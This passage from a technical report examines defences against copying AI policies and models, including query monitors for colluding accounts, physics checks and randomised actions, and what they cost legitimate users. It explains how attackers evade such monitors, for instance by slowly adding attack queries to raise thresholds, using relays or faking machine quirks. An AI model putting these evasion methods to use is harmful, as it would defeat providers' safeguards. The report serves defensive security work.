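The monitor is more useful if the provider has already identified some of the attacker's accounts. Khilar assumed that the provider had identified 30% of the colluding accounts from metadata, and added the 50 accounts most similar to them. This method found 96% to 100% of all colluders among 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, again with favourable thresholds and a known campaign size. Anthropic's method of tracing proxy networks could identify the initial accounts.

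A patient attacker can also raise the monitor's threshold by gradually adding attack queries to the traffic used to set it. Khilar increased the number of attack queries gradually over the eight weeks before the test. At full volume, the direction-only version then detected the campaign in 32% of weeks instead of 98%. Detection fell from 89% to zero for the version that scores several groups, and from 80% to 2% for the size-and-direction version. A long history of clean traffic offers little protection, because the threshold is the score that only 1% of past weeks exceeded. Weeks with attack queries begin to determine it once they make up more than 1% of the history.

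A provider can compare current traffic with an old, clean set. In the development weeks, this raised the detection rate of a slowly growing campaign from 12% to 44%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 5.2% because ordinary traffic had changed in the meantime.

### Relayed requests

Relays don't have the shortage of natural questions that limited Khilar's attackers. Moonshot's customers supplied real questions, and six requests a day is modest use for one account. If a relay's accounts have the same query distribution as ordinary users, the limit α/π applies and no monitor can tell the two groups apart by their queries.

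Real relays may not match ordinary users that closely. One account might switch between several people's conversations, or the relay might forward only the most valuable requests. DeepSeek selected users of particular coding tools, which would give its accounts an unusual mix of topics. Khilar did not simulate a relay and considers this the most important missing experiment. Anthropic uncovered the relays, but it had metadata as well as queries.

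Some copiers don't need to query the model themselves. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors. The vendors had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. The queries came from people who really wanted the answers, so a monitor had nothing to detect in them.

Khilar suggests a more active test, in which the provider slows down a suspected group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether other accounts become busier then. If they do, the accounts probably share a list of queries. If a coin toss decides each of 12 weeks, there are 4,094 possible schedules, excluding the two that slow the group down always or never. The provider calculates how large the effect would have appeared under each schedule. Chance alone would place the real schedule among the 40 largest effects less than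 1% of the time, however much ordinary traffic changes.

In simulations where the suspected group included only part of the campaign, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to other accounts. Campaigns that didn't move their work lost 40% of their queries. Alibaba's second pool of accounts and the automatic switching described by the NSA, CISA and FBI suggest that real attackers do move their work. But legitimate teams with backup accounts also trigger the test, and twelve weeks is a long time to let a suspected copier continue.

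### Fleets of identical machines

No published experiment seems to have tested this kind of monitoring on a control policy, but some differences from chat are predictable. A robot maker's customers all run the same policy on the same type of machine, so their queries resemble one another much more than chat users' queries do. Subtracting the average removes what all the machines have in common, but groups of similar machines remain. If a customer runs 40 robots in a cold store with a slippery floor, all 40 deviate from the average in the same direction, as colluding accounts would. The owner would see such groups almost every week. π would then be close to 1 for any campaign with the same distribution of states, and the detection rate for that campaign could hardly exceed the false-alarm rate.

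An attacker with a real machine also has less reason to open many accounts. A single robot can send the Hopper attack's 5 million queries in just over a day without exceeding an honest customer's usage. Fifty accounts would cut this to 33 minutes, but attackers rarely need to finish that quickly.

A machine's states are far more predictable than chat, so the server can check them against the laws of motion. The check compares each state with the one before it, so it still works when each account sends only a small part of the queries. Suppose the server needs 100 consecutive states to recognise that a client is inventing them, and then bans the account. An attack with 5 million invented states would use up 50,000 accounts. The attacker could avoid the check by opening a new session for every query, since a single state has no predecessor. The server would also have to limit how often a client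 can start a session.

The owner could also look for accounts that share physical quirks. Every real machine has slightly different friction, sensor errors and motor delays, and the owner can estimate these from the differences between predicted and actual movement. Fifty accounts with identical quirks probably get their states from one machine or simulator. Khilar recommends looking for features like this, which differ between campaigns and ordinary groups.

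For example, suppose a sensor's constant error varies between machines with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and the owner treats two values as equal if they differ by less than 0.05 degrees. Two unrelated machines then match about 5.6% of the time. If the owner compares five independent quirks that vary this much relative to the tolerance, all five match in about one in 1.75 million unrelated pairs. 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so about 29 would match by chance. These would mostly be isolated pairs, whereas fifty accounts that share one machine would form a single group with 1,225 matching pairs.

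An attacker with a simulator could give each account different friction and sensor errors. This is harder with a single real machine, because the altered readings would have to stay consistent with how the machine moves. The quirks of real machines may also be less independent than in the example, since robots from the same production batch could have similar motors.

The owner of a control policy can't easily use Khilar's active test, because a late answer only makes a chat user wait but may make a walking robot fall over. The owner could slow down only clients known to be simulators, or delay something less urgent, such as access to new software.

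If the owner also makes the machines, it can tie every account to the serial number of a machine it has sold. This would stop an attacker from creating thousands of accounts with false names, as the proxy services did. It wouldn't stop a relay, in which a company that operates robots for many customers forwards the robots' states to the owner's server, passes on the actions and keeps a copy of both. The serial numbers would be genuine, the states would obey the laws of motion, and each machine would have its own quirks.

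## What do these defences cost legitimate users?

Each defence has drawbacks for different people. Perturbed actions affect whoever owns the machine or works near it. False answers affect clients whose machines report unusual readings, and monitoring affects clients who use the policy in unusual ways.

### What an average loss can hide

CRoP limits only the expected loss of return, which was at most 0.6 points per episode in the earlier CartPole example. An average loss of 0.6 points could mean that every episode loses 0.6 points, or that one episode in 167 loses 100 points and the others lose nothing. The same applies to a single action. If its Q-value is 0.01 below the best action's, it may reduce the return slightly every time, or it may do no harm 9,999 times out of 10,000 and lose 100 points once.

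In the ensemble that Zhan and colleagues illustrate, one expert stands still in two cells next to the goal. About one trip in a hundred starts in one of these cells and never reaches the goal, which the average of 15 steps also doesn't show.

The return may not count the harm at all. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* measured a simulated car's return separately from a safety cost, which counted the steps on which the car was speeding. Disturbing the car's sensor readings to make it speed raised that cost from 0.01 to 11.93 steps per episode but lowered the return by only 4%. Purely random disturbances also did damage in simulation, where one drone went from no violations to 129 per episode of at most 300 steps, but they made no measurable difference on a small real robot. These experiments altered the controller's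 sensor readings rather than its commands, so they are only indirect evidence about randomised actions.

An owner could train a second set of Q-values for the safety cost and exclude any action that raises it. Both sets would still be estimates, and Piazza and Behzadan advise owners to allow for estimation errors when they choose ρ, the largest acceptable sacrifice. In 200-step CartPole with a discount of 1% per step, the Q-value of a good first action is about 87. If the network is accurate to within 1%, each estimate can be off by 0.87, so an action that looks 0.01 worse than the best could be 1.75 worse. The owner would have to rule out every swap to guarantee a true gap below 0.01. In practice, the errors for two actions in the same state partly cancel, but this isn't guaranteed. Errors are probably largest in states that training rarely reached, which include most near-accidents.

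### Wear, and faults that are hard to reproduce

If CRoP takes the second-best action 30% of the time and chooses independently at every step, the command switches between the two actions at 42% of steps, or 21 times a second at 50 steps per second. Switching this often can damage a motor, though it does no harm in a video game. Lee, Cao and colleagues warn that jerky movement makes robots less safe, uses more power and shortens their service life (*Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

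Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on a real quadrotor drone. An earlier neural controller, whose motor signals oscillated rapidly, drew 22.9 amperes. Controllers trained to change their commands smoothly drew 4.9 amperes on average. The oscillating controller followed the pilot's commands more closely, with an average error of 5.2 degrees per second compared with 9.3 for the smooth controllers, so a test of tracking accuracy alone would have favoured it. That controller had learned to oscillate, whereas CRoP switches at random, and nobody seems to have measured power use or wear under CRoP.

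A filter between the controller and the motors would smooth the commands but also delay them (Shamass, *ZAPS-DA*, 2026). *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) adds that filtering weakens the response to disturbances. When Mysore and colleagues added filters to a trained network in a simple simulated task, one filter caused a complete loss of control because the network had never learned to work with it. A filter would also help anyone copying the controller from video, because it would average out much of the noise in the filmed movements.

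Random actions also make faults harder to find. Suppose a robot stumbles only if it takes the second-best action at three particular steps in a row, and it has a 30% chance of doing so at each step. An engineer who recreates the situation exactly will see the stumble in 2.7% of attempts, and needs about 110 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The owner can avoid this by logging the random number generator's seed, which lets engineers replay the same sequence. The seed must then stay secret, because an attacker who had it could tell which actions were random.

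Certification raises a similar problem. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, assumes that the same input always gives the same output. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that repeated tests cannot verify that a system behaves unambiguously if it is random by design. A logged seed would make the tests repeatable, but the certifier would still have to accept every action CRoP might output in a given state.

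Regulators have only begun to deal with learned controllers. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) recommends that early machine-learning components stay fixed after training and work within defined operating conditions. The European regulator's first AI proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

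Perturbation can also hurt people whom the owner wants to help, such as those training policies on recordings published for that purpose. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* tested adding noise or random behaviour to such recordings. On one simulated drone task, the return of imitating policies fell from 740 to between −6 and 387. The contamination was meant to stop attackers from using the recordings to prepare sensor disturbances, but it worked inconsistently, and on another drone task it sometimes made the attack stronger.

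### Random answers when something breaks

Random answers to out-of-range states make the policy less useful when a legitimate user's machine leaves the range seen in training, although Zhuang and colleagues state that such answers don't reduce its usefulness. Training in a simulator usually includes many falls, so the range may cover ordinary stumbles. It is less likely to cover a broken sensor stuck at its maximum, an unusually heavy load, or a joint sensor whose zero point moved when a technician replaced it. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists responding to such unknown events among the main challenges in designing safe control systems.

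Even rare deviations can cause frequent random actions. If each of 17 readings independently leaves its range once in 100,000 steps, a robot running at 50 steps per second gets a random action about every two minutes. A broken or recalibrated sensor is worse, because it may make every action random until someone repairs it.

The random action also comes when the robot is already outside the range the policy was trained on. On a robot with six motors, a uniformly random action gives at least one motor more than 90% of its full force 47% of the time. This can push the robot further out of range, and the next action will then be random too. The true policy might have brought the robot back, although it can't be relied on outside its training range.

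A fallback chosen in advance is safer than both. Depending on the machine, it might brake, hold its position, land or switch to a simpler controller. This behaviour is predictable, and the operator can tell that something is wrong. A random action looks like any other answer, so an engineer may spend days searching for a fault in the motors.

However, attackers can easily recognise a fixed fallback and use it to find the limits of the range, just as they could with refusals. A fixed fallback would also steer the Stealthy Imitation search towards the real states, because a constant action is very easy to imitate. But random answers only double the number of queries for an attacker who sends every state twice. Against such an attacker, the owner would be sending random commands to faulty machines for very little extra protection.

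It might be better for the machine to check the range itself. If a reading were out of range, the machine would ignore the server's answer and use a fallback stored on board, while the server still answered all out-of-range queries randomly. The limits on board would have to be slightly narrower than the server's, so that a legitimate user's machine never executes a random action. Someone who took the machine apart could read the limits, but they could log its readings anyway. This approach requires the owner to control the machine's software, and nobody appears to have tested it.

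### How many flagged clients are copying?

Suppose an owner has 10,000 clients, five of whom are copying the policy. A monitor that catches 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of honest clients will flag four or five copiers and about 100 honest clients, so about 96% of the flagged clients are honest. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.045%, or about one honest client in 2,200, for half of the flagged clients to be copiers.

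At half an hour per case, reviewing these alarms takes about 50 hours. If the monitor runs every week and false alarms fall on honest clients at random, 41% of them will be flagged at least once a year. More likely, the same clients will be flagged repeatedly because their machines or sites are unusual. A second, independent check with the same error rates would leave about one honest client and four copiers flagged. But a client with an unusual site would probably fail any check based on its queries, so the second check should use other evidence, such as payment records or machine serial numbers.

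False-alarm rates can also be higher in practice than planned. Khilar advises language model providers to expect about twice the rate they set, and estimates that the version of the monitor that scores several groups would flag about 160 innocent accounts a week among 100,000.

### Customers who test the policy

Khilar also simulated legitimate customers who ran the GSM8K mathematics test from 3 or 10 accounts. The size-and-direction version of the monitor raised an alarm in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as for a real copying campaign, and in 87–88% of the later evaluation weeks. The direction-only version flagged customers with 10 accounts every time and those with 3 accounts 34% of the time. The MMLU test triggered the size-and-direction version in only 2–7% of weeks because its questions cover many subjects.

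Benchmarking, auditing and safety testing all involve systematic queries that ordinary users don't send. An auditor who wants to know how a CartPole controller behaves might try 20 values of each of the four readings, which makes 160,000 states. This is more than the minimum for a round of Stealthy Imitation. The states also don't follow from one another as a real cart's would, so a check against the laws of motion would flag the auditor almost immediately.

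False answers are a bigger problem for an auditor than an alarm, because they make the results wrong. Safety tests deliberately use extreme states. If the server returned random actions in those states, the auditor would be testing the defence and might report dangerous behaviour that the policy doesn't have. Perturbed answers within the normal range would also distort a comparison between two suppliers.

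An owner can register auditors and give them undisturbed access, perhaps through a single declared account. Copiers will try to register too, as they did for Anthropic's security research accounts, so the owner has to check who each applicant is. Independent auditors may also not want to depend on permission from the company they are testing.

### What the server has to record

A query monitor needs data about how clients use their machines. A robot's states can reveal when a factory is working, its production rate and where the robot goes, and camera images show the premises. A robot that sends 17 four-byte readings 50 times per second produces about 290 megabytes of data per day, and 10,000 such robots produce almost 3 terabytes.

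Some checks require the server to store much less query data than others. A check against the laws of motion needs only the last state and action, plus a count of recent errors. To compare averages and correlations with those of normal traffic, the server can keep 170 running totals for 17 readings and delete the states. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test and the search for coordinated accounts, in the forms tested so far, need the individual queries. Identifying machines by their physical quirks would also let the policy's owner recognise a robot after it is sold to another company.

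Deleting the raw data doesn't remove every risk. Khilar warns that combining all users' queries into one statistic can create side channels, indirect ways for information to leak. For example, if the treatment of one account depends on what other accounts send, someone who watches that treatment may learn about the other users. Deleting records to protect privacy can also be unfair to a client who needs them to contest an alarm.

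### What to do after an alarm

Khilar treats an alarm as a reason for human review, not as proof. A review causes the client little inconvenience if the service continues in the meantime. The owner could ask what the client is testing or which machine is sending the queries.

Rate limits are less useful for controllers than for chat. A limit of 50 queries per second doesn't affect a legitimate robot, but it still lets an attacker finish the Hopper attack in just over a day. To stretch the attack's 5 million queries over a year, the server would have to accept only one query every six seconds, which is too slow to keep a robot upright. Amir and colleagues argue that rate limits and usage fees may make copying unattractive for large policies trained on data from many robots. Such policies probably take far more queries to copy than the Hopper policy.

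Slowing down a suspected group of accounts also slows down its innocent members. Khilar estimates that each detection would slow down 16 to 42 legitimate accounts, based on the accuracy measured among 5,000 to 7,552 accounts. Teams that automatically move work to backup accounts would also trigger Khilar's follow-up test 82–98% of the time. The owner of a controller could limit new sessions instead of delaying answers to a machine that is already running.

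Degraded answers are the most dangerous response to an uncertain alarm. In the example with 10,000 clients, degrading the commands sent to 4 or 5 copiers would also degrade those sent to about 100 honest clients, possibly without their knowledge. Suspension is visible to the client, and a machine with an onboard fallback can stop safely. But automatic suspension makes sense only if the benefit of stopping one copier outweighs the harm of wrongly cutting off 22 honest clients. An alarm is much more likely to be correct when the case has been reviewed and there is evidence from outside the queries, but even then the owner should give notice before stopping a working machine.

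The table compares the main defences. Results from image classifiers and language models are labelled.

| Defence | Attacker it addresses | Measured effect | Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random suboptimal actions | Anyone who sees the actions | Copies generally score lower early in training | Up to 3% fewer steps in CartPole; wear and rare accidents unmeasured | Owner, people near the machine |
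| Policy ensemble | Observer whose copy has no memory | Copy takes 44 steps, ensemble 16 | Shortest routes take 9; some trips never finish | Users of the machine |
| Perturbed probabilities | Client with query access | Classifiers: accuracy of a digit copy falls from 99% to 70% | Less than 1 point of accuracy | All clients |
| Perturbed text | Client who trains a student | Language models: student falls from 57% to 34%, or 52% if it reweights | Teacher falls from 87% to 82% and takes 2.9 times as long | All clients |
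| Hidden noise in recordings | Anyone who trains on them | Success falls from 63–85% to 0–33% | Recordings become poor training data | Honest learners |
| Random answers out of range | Client who doesn't know the range | Return ratio falls from 47–101% to 0–7% | Random commands after faults or recalibration | Operators, people near the machine |
| Monitoring one client | Copier with one account | Classifiers: accuracy of a road-sign copy falls from 94% to 7%, or from 90% to 54% if the attacker starts with real pictures | False alarms, stored queries | Unusual clients |
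| Monitoring many accounts | Copier with many accounts | Language models: detects 86–100% of simple campaigns, almost none built from real users' questions | About 2% false alarms; flags 34–100% of narrow benchmark runs | Testers, teams with several accounts |
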